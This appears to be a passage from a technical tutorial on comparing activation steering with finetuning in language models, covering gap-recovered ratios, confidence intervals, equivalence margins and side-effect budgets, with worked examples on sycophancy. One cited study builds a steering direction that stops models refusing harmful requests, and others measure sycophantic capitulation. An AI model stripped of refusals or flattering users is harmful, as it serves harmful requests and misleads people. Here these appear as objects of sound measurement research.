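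Averaging the ratios can distort the result further, because small gaps count as much as large ones. Venhoff and colleagues report 76% for models trained by reinforcement learning, which is the mean of twelve ratios from four models on three tests. Their smallest model has gaps of only 9.3 and 9.7 points on the two harder tests, and it recovers 95% and 107% of them. The 7B and 32B models have gaps of 22 to 35 points on those tests and recover 49% to 60%. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 73%, which is only slightly lower than 76%, but the average does not show that the larger models recover less on harder problems.

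### Scores with and without limits

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, use the same ratio with steering as the reference. They built steering directions into the weights of five models, then finetuned all the weights on ordinary data and measured how much of the steering effect survived. One direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and the other made their answers shorter. On average, 31% of the effect on refusals and 73% of the effect on length remained after supervised finetuning.

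Glass and colleagues warn that these two figures are not directly comparable, because a refusal rate must lie between 0 and 1, while response length has no practical upper limit. Steering cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful prompts from 96% to 1%, so the ratio of finetuning's effect to steering's could not have exceeded 96/95, or 101%, even if finetuning had removed every refusal. Steering shortened the same model's answers from 169.8 tokens to 85.1, and finetuning shortened them to 70.2, which gives a ratio of 118%. An average of the two ratios would therefore have no clear meaning.

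Even within a single test, the share of the gap recovered depends on the scale used. Suppose a model contradicts false claims in 50% of conversations by default, 90% with a steering vector and 99% after finetuning. The vector recovers 40 of 49 points, or 82% of the gap, but the steered model still agrees with a false claim ten times as often as the finetuned one. On the log-odds scale, where moving from 90% to 99% is a larger step than moving from 50% to 90%, the same vector recovers only 48%. Both scales are valid, but when failures are rare and serious, the remaining failure rate is usually the more useful figure to report.

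### Uncertainty

The ratio also inherits the sampling error of all three scores. On MATH, the vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 65.27 and full training 70.44, a difference of 5.17 points. If each score came from 500 independent single answers, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.704 \times 0.296 + 0.653 \times 0.347}{500}} \approx 0.029,$$

or 2.9 points. The difference is then about 1.8 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 11.0 points. The true error is probably smaller, since averaging eight answers per problem removes some of the randomness, and both models answered the same problems.

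A *paired test* accounts for the fact that both models answer the same problems. Problems that are easy for both models or hard for both give little evidence about which model is better. With one answer per problem, the difference depends only on the problems where exactly one model is right. Suppose that among 500 problems only the reference solves 63 and only the intervention solves 37. The difference is 26 problems, or 5.2 points, and the standard error is close to $\sqrt{63 + 37} = 10$ problems, or 2 points. The difference is then 2.6 standard errors instead of 1.8. With eight answers per problem, the evaluator subtracts one model's average from the other's on each problem, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of problems to get the standard error. A paired test needs results for individual problems, which is a good reason to publish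 them.

The ratio needs an interval too, and the *bootstrap* is a simple way to get one. It draws 500 problems at random from the 500 in the test, with repeats allowed, recalculates the ratio, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Each draw must keep the three models' answers to a problem together, because all three scores depend on how hard that problem is. Glass and colleagues did this with 10,000 draws. For Llama-3.1-8B, 47% of the effect on refusals survived supervised finetuning, with an interval from 38% to 57% based on 100 prompts.

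These intervals become very wide when the reference is only slightly above the floor. If the gap is 41.7 points, as for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, an error of 2.9 points in the difference between intervention and reference changes the ratio by 7 percentage points. If the gap is 9.5 points, as for Qwen2.5-1.5B with the few-shot floor, the same error changes the ratio by 31 percentage points. Both figures ignore the error in the gap itself. Glass and colleagues attribute a low value for Qwen3-14B partly to a small denominator. Steering had shortened the model's answers by only 13.7 tokens, so each extra token after finetuning lowered the ratio by 7 percentage points.

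In the worst case, the data do not rule out that the reference is no better than the floor. The denominator could then be zero or negative, and the bootstrap produces huge ratios of both signs. Fieller's method, a standard formula for the interval of a ratio, gives no finite interval here. It is more sensible to report the two differences, each with its own interval, instead of the ratio.

Resampling test problems does not capture differences between training runs. Glass and colleagues repeated the finetuning five times for one condition and got refusal rates between 13% and 16%, so the choice of prompts was a larger source of uncertainty there than the training run. Results varied far more across seeds in the subliminal-learning experiments described earlier. If several runs exist, the bootstrap should resample runs as well as problems.

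Reported error margins are also easy to misread. Venhoff and colleagues give the floor of Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH as 39.1 ± 0.1. The model answered each problem once, with greedy decoding, and the judge graded that answer three times, so the 0.1 reflects only the judge's inconsistency. The standard error from using 500 problems is about 2.2 points.

### Showing that two methods match

By the rough calculation above, the 5.17-point difference on MATH is not significant at the 5% level. This doesn't show that the vectors match full training, because the interval includes a shortfall of 10 points as well as zero. Small or noisy tests are more likely to produce non-significant differences, so if non-significance counted as a match, weaker experiments would find matches more often.

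Even when two scores are identical, the share of the gap recovered remains uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 87.22 on GSM8K both with vectors and after full training, but under the same simplified assumptions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.1 to 4.1 points. Finetuning raised the score by 21.2 points, so the true share of the gap recovered could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 120%.

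To claim a match, the evaluator needs an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, chosen before seeing the results. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against the intervention being worse by at least the margin and one against it being better by at least the margin. At the 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that interval is about ±3.5 points, so the data would support equivalence within 4 points but not within 2.

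If only a shortfall matters, the first of these tests is enough, and the claim is called *non-inferiority*. This suits many comparisons with finetuning, because few people would object if a steering vector did better.

Showing that two models match within a narrow margin requires a large test. Suppose both models have a true accuracy of 68% and the margin is 2 points. With independent single answers, an evaluator would need about 9,300 problems for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence. With paired answers that disagree on a fifth of the problems, about 4,300 would be enough. A test of 500 problems can detect a large shortfall but can rarely establish a match this close.

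Setting the margin in points is safer than setting it as a share of the gap. Requiring an intervention to recover at least 90% of the gap would allow a shortfall of 4.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH. For the 32B model of Ouyang and colleagues on GSM8K, it would allow only 0.26 points, which is too small a difference to matter to most users or for most tests to detect.

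## Counting side effects and generalization

A behaviour score can improve while the model gets worse. As a steering vector gets stronger, the shift it adds to the residual stream eventually overwhelms what the model had computed, and fluency, knowledge and arithmetic suffer. A judge that scores only sycophancy may then give a good score to a model that has stopped flattering users because it writes nonsense. The combined score in *AxBench* penalizes nonsense in the response being scored, but doesn't detect damage to unrelated tasks.

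Finetuning on a narrow set of examples can also weaken abilities that the examples don't use, which is called forgetting. The model may learn the format of the examples better than the behaviour they are meant to teach. Both problems tend to grow with more training, just as the damage from steering grows with its strength, so the result of a comparison depends on the amount of training and the steering strength.

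### Comparing at the same loss

Every steering strength gives two numbers, a behaviour score and a loss in general ability. So does every saved checkpoint of a finetuning run. For a method $m$ and a permitted loss $c$, the figure to compare is the best behaviour score within that limit:

$$B_m(c) = \max\{B_m(s) : L_m(s) \le c\}.$$

Here $s$ runs over the strengths or checkpoints tested, and $L_m(s)$ is the loss at each. The following example uses invented numbers. The model is meant to contradict a user's false claims, and its general ability is measured by accuracy on unrelated questions.

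| Setting | Contradicts false claims | General accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 40% | 65.0% | – |
| Steering, strength 1 | 56% | 64.7% | 0.3 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 70% | 64.1% | 0.9 |
| Steering, strength 3 | 78% | 61.5% | 3.5 |
| Steering, strength 4 | 75% | 54.0% | 11.0 |
| Finetuning, 100 steps | 54% | 64.2% | 0.8 |
| Finetuning, 200 steps | 68% | 63.1% | 1.9 |
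| Finetuning, 400 steps | 85% | 61.8% | 3.2 |
| Finetuning, 800 steps | 92% | 59.0% | 6.0 |

Finetuning's best score is 92% and steering's is 78%, and steering achieves 73% of finetuning's improvement. If general accuracy can fall by at most one point, steering leads by 70% to 54%. If it can fall by four points, finetuning leads again, by 85% to 78%. A paper that reported only the last checkpoint and the strongest useful vector would not show this reversal.

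Experimenters should put as much work into the finetuning curve as into the steering curve. Besides saving checkpoints, they can try lower learning rates or mix ordinary text into the training data. They can also scale the finished weight change, using $W + \lambda\Delta W$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which takes little compute and adjusts the strength of finetuning after training. As before, the final scores should come from questions that were not used to choose the setting.

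### A vector that generalized better than one finetuned layer

The experiment that Turner proposed for sycophancy in 2023, with steering and finetuning both confined to layer 15, produced an early claim that steering generalizes better than finetuning. The vector came from *contrastive activation addition* (CAA), which compares activations at the letters of paired multiple-choice answers. The finetuned models learned to prefer one of the two letters. Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, then judged free-form answers from Llama-2-7b-chat. The table gives the share it rated sycophantic:

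| Model | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Not finetuned | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Finetuned against sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Adding the vector raised sycophancy by 14 points and finetuning raised it by 4.5, so the methods differ clearly only when used to increase sycophancy. Combining them raised it to 32.5%, six points higher than if the two gains had added up, although Turner warns that this is a single data point. The vector still worked after finetuning, even though the team had computed it on the original model.

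The training worked in its own format, with the finetuned models picking the intended letter on more than 95% of new multiple-choice questions, but it carried over poorly to free text. Turner's explanation is that once the model chooses the trained letter with near certainty, it has nothing more to learn from the example, while its activations can still differ between the two answers. Greenblatt's objection to the training format suggests a simpler explanation, that a model can learn to produce a letter without changing how it writes. Finetuning on full written answers would help decide between the two. If the finetuned model then matched the vector, the multiple-choice format was probably the cause.

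Turner reports how the vectors affect performance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The corrigibility vector, which changes how readily the model accepts correction, lowered the average probability of the right answer by about six points, while the hallucination and coordination vectors hardly changed it. There are no matching figures for the finetuned models, so we can't compare the two methods at an equal loss of MMLU performance.

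The comparison with prompting was even weaker. The prompts showed example answers but did not ask the model to avoid sycophancy, and the non-sycophantic examples seemed to make the 13-billion-parameter model more sycophantic. In the post's comments, a team member agreed that the criticism was fair and that better prompts would make the results easier to interpret.

Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) say in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that the method works "over and on top of" finetuning and "minimally reduces capabilities". Later work tested the second claim more strictly.

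### The same method under a loss budget

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how far CAA can change behaviour within a fixed loss. The study covers four chat models of seven to eight billion parameters, including Llama-2-7b-chat, and seven behaviours, among them sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The behaviour score is the probability the model assigns to the answer that shows the behaviour, out of two possible answers.

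For each behaviour, Raj first chose the layer where steering had the largest effect, then chose a strength separately for increasing and for decreasing the behaviour. A strength qualified only if the lower confidence bound of the accuracy change stayed within the budget on three tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). The budgets were one, three and five percentage points. Raj then kept the layer and strength fixed and repeated the measurements on new questions.

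| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable strength | Passed again on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

To pass the second time, a setting needed a clear gain in behaviour and an acceptable loss on all three tests. The gains were stable, averaging 12.5 points of probability during selection and 12.4 on new questions, so most failures came from the losses. None of Llama 2's three settings at the one-point budget passed, so "minimally" seems optimistic for that model, at least by this strict standard.

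Raj acknowledges that cautious confidence bounds may explain part of the low pass rate. For example, if steering corrects the model's answers to 45 of 1,500 questions and makes its answers to 45 others wrong, accuracy is unchanged. But the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy is still more than a percentage point below zero, so the setting fails.

The budget also limits losses only on the abilities it covers. Under the three-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic problems fell by 10.2 points on average, more than three times the loss permitted on the protected tests. The GSM8K test used just 64 questions, however, and the fall was clear in only 14 of the 56 individual cases. Accuracy probably fell further on GSM8K because an arithmetic answer requires a long series of good predictions, all made under steering, while a multiple-choice answer requires only one.

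Raj also compared CAA with random directions that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. CAA changed the behaviour by 12.4 points on average, and the random directions hardly changed it. The measure of disturbance was the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the original next-token probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

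It is zero when the two agree on every token $x$. The same matching would work for finetuning, with checkpoints in place of random directions. The study has no finetuned reference, so it shows how much CAA achieves within a budget but not whether finetuning would achieve more. A layer chosen for its effect on behaviour may not be the one with the smallest side effects, so a joint search over layers and strengths could do better.

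### Pinpoint tuning against sycophancy

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, did include full finetuning, and they measured what it cost. Their own method, *pinpoint tuning*, trains only the attention heads most involved in a behaviour. (A layer's attention consists of several heads, each of which gathers information from other tokens in its own way.)

They studied what happens when a user challenges an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" To find the relevant heads, they ran the model on this challenge and on a version in which the user agrees. They copied one head's output from the second run into the first, kept the other heads fixed, and measured how much less likely the model became to begin with "Apologies" instead of "Yes". They repeated this for every head, ranked the heads by the effect, and trained the top 32 in the 7B models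 and the top 64, about 4% of the total, in Llama-2-13B.

The training conversations came from four question-answering datasets. In half of the templates the assistant defends a correct answer, and in the other half it apologizes for a wrong one. Full finetuning used the same data. The first score in the table is the share of initially correct answers that the model keeps after being challenged. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and HumanEval asks for short programs. The KL column gives each trained model's divergence from the original on ordinary web text.

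| Model | Training | Keeps right answer | StrategyQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 21.2 | 37.0 | 24.7 | 16.5 | – |
| | Full | 80.0 | 20.1 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 0.049 |
| | Pinpoint | 80.3 | 43.8 | 23.5 | 17.7 | 0.004 |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 18.9 | 64.2 | 33.9 | 23.2 | – |
| | Full | 84.1 | 60.9 | 25.3 | 18.3 | 0.048 |
| | Pinpoint | 86.7 | 65.3 | 35.5 | 20.7 | 0.003 |
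| Mistral-7B | None | 63.6 | 65.8 | 42.6 | 29.3 | – |
| | Full | 78.5 | 8.2 | 32.5 | 20.1 | 0.105 |
| | Pinpoint | 84.7 | 66.7 | 43.8 | 36.0 | 0.001 |

On Llama-2-7B the two methods happen to reach almost the same behaviour score, so their side effects can be compared directly. Full finetuning lost 10.1 points on GSM8K and 14.0 on HumanEval, while pinpoint tuning lost 1.2 points on GSM8K and gained 1.2 on HumanEval. Pinpoint tuning is clearly better by this comparison, and the results for the other models also favour it.

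Each model has only one finetuned reference point, and it is probably not a good one. Finetuned Mistral scores 8.2% on StrategyQA, where guessing yes or no would score about 50%, so most of its answers were probably in a form that the grader did not accept. This is a real side effect, but it is different from losing the ability to reason, and a grader that accepted any clear yes or no would distinguish the two.

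The learning rate may explain much of the damage. Chen and colleagues also trained three Qwen models and found that tuning changed their general scores less than it did for Llama and Mistral. They suggest that Qwen's original training made it more robust. A simpler explanation is that the peak learning rate for full finetuning was ten times lower on the two smaller Qwen models than on the Llama models. If this is right, a lower learning rate would also have done less harm to Llama. The training lengths also differed, with 120 steps for full finetuning and 240 for pinpoint tuning on the 7B and 13B Llama models. Testing saved checkpoints at several learning rates would show whether any fully finetuned model keeps its answers as often without the drop in general scores.

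Controls on Llama-2-13B help to separate the choice of heads from the restriction to a few weights:

| Training | Does not admit an error | Keeps right answer | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 61.6 | 84.1 | 60.9 | 25.3 |
| Pinpoint, top 64 heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 35.5 |
| Random 64 heads | 60.1 | 74.1 | – | – |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 70.0 | 79.7 | 66.0 | 37.9 |
| LoRA on the top heads | 86.3 | 86.2 | 66.7 | 36.9 |

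After tuning the top 64 heads, the model kept its right answers 12.7 points more often than after tuning random heads, so the choice of heads mattered. Choosing heads was not necessary to protect general ability, because ordinary LoRA preserved it at least as well. Pinpoint tuning's advantage over LoRA is that the model keeps its right answers seven points more often.

A model that never changed its answers would get 100% on both sycophancy measures, so even those scores don't show whether a model corrects fewer of its mistakes. The published accuracies before and after the challenge allow a rough estimate of how often Llama-2-13B corrects itself. The original model is right on 49.0% of questions and keeps 18.9% of those answers, which accounts for 9.2 points of its 30.3% accuracy after the challenge. The other 21.1 points must be wrong answers that it corrected, or about 41% of its wrong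 answers. For the pinpoint-tuned model, the same calculation gives about 13%. Its accuracy after the challenge is still higher, at 47.6%, so the tuning helps overall, but part of the reduction in sycophancy comes from the model keeping its answers more often even when they are wrong.

### Eleven side effects at once

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang and colleagues replaced a handful of ability tests with eleven measures. These cover fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Most steering methods ran at 14 strengths. Each loss counts as a share of the measure's full range, and the composite is the average:

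$$\text{composite} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_{0,j} - x_j}{s_j}.$$

Here $x_{0,j}$ and $x_j$ are the scores on measure $j$ before and after the intervention, and $s_j$ is the measure's range. The sign is reversed for measures where lower scores are better. Heyman and Vandeputte's token-dependent method, applied at every layer at its selected strength, had a composite of 0.11 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.12 on Gemma-2-9B. An average of 0.11 can mean a modest loss on every measure or the complete collapse of one ability, so the eleven separate losses should be reported with it.

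The choice of weights could also decide which method looks best. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked for each set whether any method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting with a lower weighted total of side effects. When all sets of weights were equally likely, this happened in less than 0.2% of draws on either model. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, it happened in 11% of draws on the smaller model and 8% on the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

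The study includes full finetuning, but with only one learning rate and one checkpoint. On the smaller model, the batch settings imply only eight weight updates, compared with 48 for LoRA. Finetuning therefore appears as a single point where most steering methods have a curve. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, where the first three columns are changes in ratings from 0 to 2 on English prompts:

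| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Combined gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| RePS vector | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Full finetuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| Token-dependent steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |

At nearly the same gain in concept score, the RePS vector lost more than four times as much relevance as prompting, and full finetuning lost more than LoReFT. The second difference is less certain because full finetuning was scored on only 13 concepts. On the larger model, full finetuning and LoRA had similar gains (0.86 and 0.82), but full finetuning lost 0.53 points of relevance and LoRA lost 0.19. Full finetuning could probably do better than this, given how little tuning it received.

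Finetuning was also the method most sensitive to its training data. Yang and colleagues trained each method on the smaller model with five different sets of 24 examples per concept. The standard deviation of the combined score across sets was 0.16 for finetuning, 0.10 for LoRA and 0.08 for RePS vectors. Some of a finetuned model's side effects may therefore depend on which examples happened to be in a small dataset, and training on more examples would reduce them.

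### Tests to run on both sides

New prompts should differ from the training prompts in topic and situation as well as wording. Chen and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on questions in which users state their views first, and counted how often the model chose the answer that matched those views. The rate was 83.5% for the original model, 80.7% after full finetuning and 81.3% after pinpoint tuning. Both methods had raised the share of right answers kept after a challenge by more than 65 points but hardly changed this other form of sycophancy, so both models had mainly learned how to respond to a challenge.

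Raj computed sycophancy vectors on questions about language-technology research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases. In the nine cases where the vector had a clear effect on its original topic, it kept a median of 46.5% of that effect on the new topic. In Yang and colleagues' tests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most steering methods kept their effect on the target concept but reduced relevance and fluency more than in English. Side effects should therefore be measured again on the new prompts, because measurements on the old ones may underestimate them.

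The test should also include free text if the training or the vector came from multiple-choice questions. Finetuning did badly on this in Turner's experiment, but steering can too. Raj had a judge model rate free-form answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behaviour, using settings from the three-point budget:

| Behaviour | Steered to decrease | No steering | Steered to increase |
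|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved in the intended direction both when steering was meant to increase it and when it was meant to decrease it. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it, although the same kind of vector had worked on multiple-choice questions. The smaller differences are uncertain because there were 24 prompts per behaviour and the judge was not checked against human ratings.

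At least one test of unrelated tasks should require long written answers, and at least one should not be used to choose the strength or checkpoint. Evaluators should count format failures separately for any model that must follow an answer format, so that a result like Mistral's 8.2% is easy to interpret. If the intervention changes the model's knowledge, the tests should also cover closely related facts, as the neighbourhood score does for knowledge editing.

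Long conversations are the least explored case. None of these experiments goes beyond a question, a challenge and a final answer, although users often repeat a challenge several times. A vector acts on every new token, so small disturbances can build up as the model reads its own earlier text. The effects of finetuning on short conversations may fade or turn into a habit, such as apologizing in every reply. A simple test is to have the user repeat a false claim over ten or more turns and score the behaviour and fluency at each turn.

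Such a test should count responses that fail to end as failures. Raj removed 12 of 288 sets of matched answers before judging because at least one answer in each was still running after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven when steering against refusal and five when steering towards hallucination. Removing them was reasonable for judging the content of the answers, but a model's failure to stop writing is a serious side effect for users.

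## Finding out why an intervention falls short

A steering vector that recovers 40% of the finetuning gain may be a poor vector, or a good one applied at the wrong layer. Both problems can produce the same score, but they need different fixes. An *intermediate reference*, a method between the intervention and full finetuning, can distinguish these cases. Ideally, it differs from the intervention in only one respect. If it then scores higher, that difference accounts for at least part of the shortfall.

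Five possible causes need different tests:

| Possible cause | Intermediate reference | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor estimate or poor training | A trained vector instead of a computed one, at the same place, with a search over learning rates | The new vector closes most of the gap |
| Wrong place | The same kind of vector at other layers, or at another point inside the layer | Another place scores clearly higher |
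| Too few places | The same kind of vector at every layer and every token | The score rises as places are added, and no single place does well |
| A constant shift is not enough | An input-dependent adapter or LoRA of the same size | It clearly beats the best constant vector |
| The model lacks the knowledge | The unmodified model, given good prompts, worked examples and repeated attempts | The model fails however one asks, and the intervention does much better on material the model does know |

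Changing one thing at a time can still mislead if an intervention has two faults. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a computed vector at layer 10 makes a model contradict 45% of false claims, and full finetuning reaches 90%. Training the vector at layer 10 gives 50%, and moving the computed vector to layer 15 gives 52%, so the way the vector was obtained and the choice of layer both look like minor faults. A trained vector at layer 15 might still reach 75%. At least some combinations of changes are therefore worth testing.

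### Poor estimates and failed training

The clearest measurement of a poor estimate comes from image models. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* takes image models that reinforcement learning has improved and tries to reproduce the improvement with constant vectors in the original model. One set of vectors is computed, as the average difference between the two models' activations. The other set is trained to make the original model's output match the improved model's. Both sets act at the same places and contain the same number of values. These are the shares of the improvement they recovered on the image generator SD3.5-M:

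| What reinforcement learning rewarded | Computed vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Images that people prefer | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Correct rendering of requested text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| The requested objects and composition | 12.2% | 95.9% |

With only the computed vectors, one would have concluded that a constant shift can't teach a model to render text.

The computed vectors failed for different reasons on images and text. For preferred images, they pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short, and scaling them to the length of the trained vectors closed about 60% of the difference between the two sets. For text, they pointed in the wrong direction. The component of the trained vectors at right angles to the computed ones kept 96% of the gain, so changing the strength of the computed vectors would not have fixed the problem. A likely reason is that averaging gives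 weight to every large change in the activations, whether or not it affects the output.

Language models show a similar difference, although the evidence is less direct because it compares scores from separate studies. On the *AxBench* concepts at layer 10, a computed vector scored 0.297 and a well-tuned trained vector scored 0.663.

An intervention can also fall short because its training failed. The usual signs are a training loss that hardly falls, accuracy at chance on the training examples themselves, and a best learning rate at the edge of the range. On the image model, vectors trained directly on the reward recovered 103.6% of the gain for preferred images and 104.6% for text. The other trained vectors therefore also fell short because of how they were fitted, not because of the limits of a constant shift.

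### From a weight change to an activation change

To judge whether an intervention is in the wrong place, it helps to know which changes each place allows. Adila and colleagues work this out for the gated MLP, the kind found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. For an input $h$, it computes

$$a_g = W_g h, \qquad a_u = W_u h, \qquad m = \phi(a_g) \odot a_u, \qquad y = W_d m.$$

The function $\phi$ acts on each number separately, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. The vector $m$ contains the MLP's hidden features. The down-projection matrix $W_d$ turns them into an output of the same length as the residual stream.

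Finetuning changes all three matrices. The changes to $W_g$ and $W_u$ shift $a_g$ by $\Delta W_g h$ and $a_u$ by $\Delta W_u h$. If the shifts are small, the product rule gives the change in the hidden features:

$$\Delta m \approx (\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u) \odot (\Delta W_g h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (\Delta W_u h).$$

The new output is $(W_d + \Delta W_d)(m + \Delta m)$. Multiplying this out, subtracting the old output $W_d m$ and dropping the product of two small changes, $\Delta W_d \Delta m$, leaves

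$$\Delta y_{\text{FT}} \approx \Delta W_d\, m + W_d\big[(\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u) \odot (\Delta W_g h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (\Delta W_u h)\big].$$

Now suppose that the weights stay fixed and steering adds $\delta$ to the MLP's input. Then $a_g$ shifts by $W_g \delta$ and $a_u$ by $W_u \delta$, and the same steps give

$$\Delta y_{\text{pre}} \approx W_d\big[(\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u) \odot (W_g \delta) + \phi(a_g) \odot (W_u \delta)\big].$$

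The two brackets have the same form, so steering before the MLP can approximate the changes to $W_g$ and $W_u$ if some $\delta$ makes $W_g\delta$ close to $\Delta W_g h$ and $W_u\delta$ close to $\Delta W_u h$. But steering there adds no term that corresponds to $\Delta W_d\, m$, the change in the down-projection times the hidden features. For example, if a row of $W_d$ is all zeros, the MLP writes nothing to the corresponding coordinate of the residual stream, whatever its input. Finetuning can make the MLP write there by changing the row.

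*Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, a blog post by Adila and Cooper about the same work, gives the exact condition. If $A(h)$ is the matrix that collects everything multiplying $\delta$, steering can supply the missing term only if $\Delta W_d\, m$ lies in the column space of $A(h)$, which is contained in the column space of $W_d$.

This condition is usually met for any single token. In Llama-3.1-8B, $W_d$ has 14,336 columns and only 4,096 rows, so its columns normally span the whole output space and some $\delta$ will usually work. But that $\delta$ differs from token to token and may have to be so large that the approximation no longer holds. A constant vector or a simple function of $h$ is therefore unlikely to supply the term for all tokens at once.

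### Steering after the whole block

Adding $\delta$ to the MLP's output avoids this problem, since $\delta = \Delta y_{\text{FT}}$ would reproduce the MLP's whole change. But finetuning also changes attention, whose output joins the residual stream before the MLP. The residual stream at that point is $u = h + \text{Attn}(h)$. Adila and colleagues steer the output of the block (one complete layer, attention and MLP together), which is $u + \text{MLP}(u)$.

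For a constant vector, moving from the MLP's output to the block's output changes nothing, because

$$u + (\text{MLP}(u) + \delta) = (u + \text{MLP}(u)) + \delta.$$

Adding $\delta$ after the MLP differs from adding it after the block only in what an input-dependent $\delta$ can depend on. After the MLP, it can depend only on the MLP's output, whereas after the block it can depend on everything in the residual stream. If $W_d$ is zero, for example, the MLP's output is zero for every token, so any function of it is constant, but a function of the block's output can still vary with the input. So if a constant vector fails at the MLP's output, moving it past the residual addition won't fix it, but the same move may well improve a low-rank adapter.

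Even when placed after the block, an adapter receives only the sum of the two parts, so it cannot always treat them separately. Changing the MLP's weights can alter one part without affecting the other. Adila and colleagues therefore also trained a LoRA and an adapter together, forcing their outputs to be orthogonal. On GSM8K with Gemma-3-1B, the combination scored 24.4%, compared with 23.8% for a rank-16 LoRA alone, 23.4% for full finetuning and 21.6% for the adapter alone. The benefit over LoRA alone was therefore small.

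### What the oracle can and cannot tell

The oracle is the finetuned model's activation minus the base model's at the same point, which is the shift each token would need. To diagnose why an intervention falls short, a researcher can check how large this shift is in each layer and how much it varies.

The theory leaves out the product of the changes to $W_d$ and $m$, so it applies only when finetuning makes small changes to both. If each changes by 1%, the omitted product is about 0.01% of the output. If each changes by 30%, it is about 9%, which is too large to ignore. Adila and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but their experiments don't measure where it begins to matter.

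The analysis also treats one layer at a time. The oracle at layer 10 includes the effects of everything finetuning changed in layers 1 to 9, so adding an oracle shift at every layer would count the early changes repeatedly. The image study avoided this by working through the blocks in order and measuring each difference with the earlier vectors already applied.

Approximating the oracle can also give disappointing results. Adila and Cooper fitted the best linear map from activations to oracle shifts and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the finetuned model's. The match was no better than ReFT's, yet linear adapters trained directly on the task came close to full finetuning in accuracy. Similarly, in the image models, matching average activations worked much worse than matching outputs. A vector or adapter trained on the task itself may therefore succeed even when a fit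 to the oracle fails.

### A worked diagnosis

Two methods that steer attention heads show how to apply these tests. *LoFiT* (2024) describes a method that first learns which heads matter for a task and then trains a constant offset for each of them. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, present JoLA, which learns the choice of heads and the changes to them together. For a head's output $z$, JoLA computes

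$$z' = (1 + g_m m) \odot z + g_a a.$$

Here $m$ rescales the output and $a$ shifts it, while the gates $g_m$ and $g_a$, between 0 and 1, can switch off either change.

Adila and colleagues compared both methods with their own smallest interventions, which act after each block. These are the scores on Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%:

| Method | Parameters trained in Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
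|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 100% | 58.2 | 51.4 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| LoFiT | 0.001% | 49.2 | 49.6 | 77.8 | 48.7 |
| JoLA | 0.003% | 48.7 | 51.2 | 75.7 | 50.3 |
| One vector per layer | 0.001% | 57.6 | 51.4 | 79.0 | 86.6 |
| Rank-1 adapter | 0.003% | 52.0 | 51.8 | 80.2 | 85.9 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, LoFiT scores 37.9 points less than one trained vector per layer. Both methods use 0.001% of the parameters, so parameter count does not explain the difference. Input dependence does not explain it either, because both methods add constants. Both also act in every layer, since Adila and colleagues applied LoFiT to all heads, and the model can evidently do the task. The remaining possible causes are where in each layer the methods act and how they are trained.

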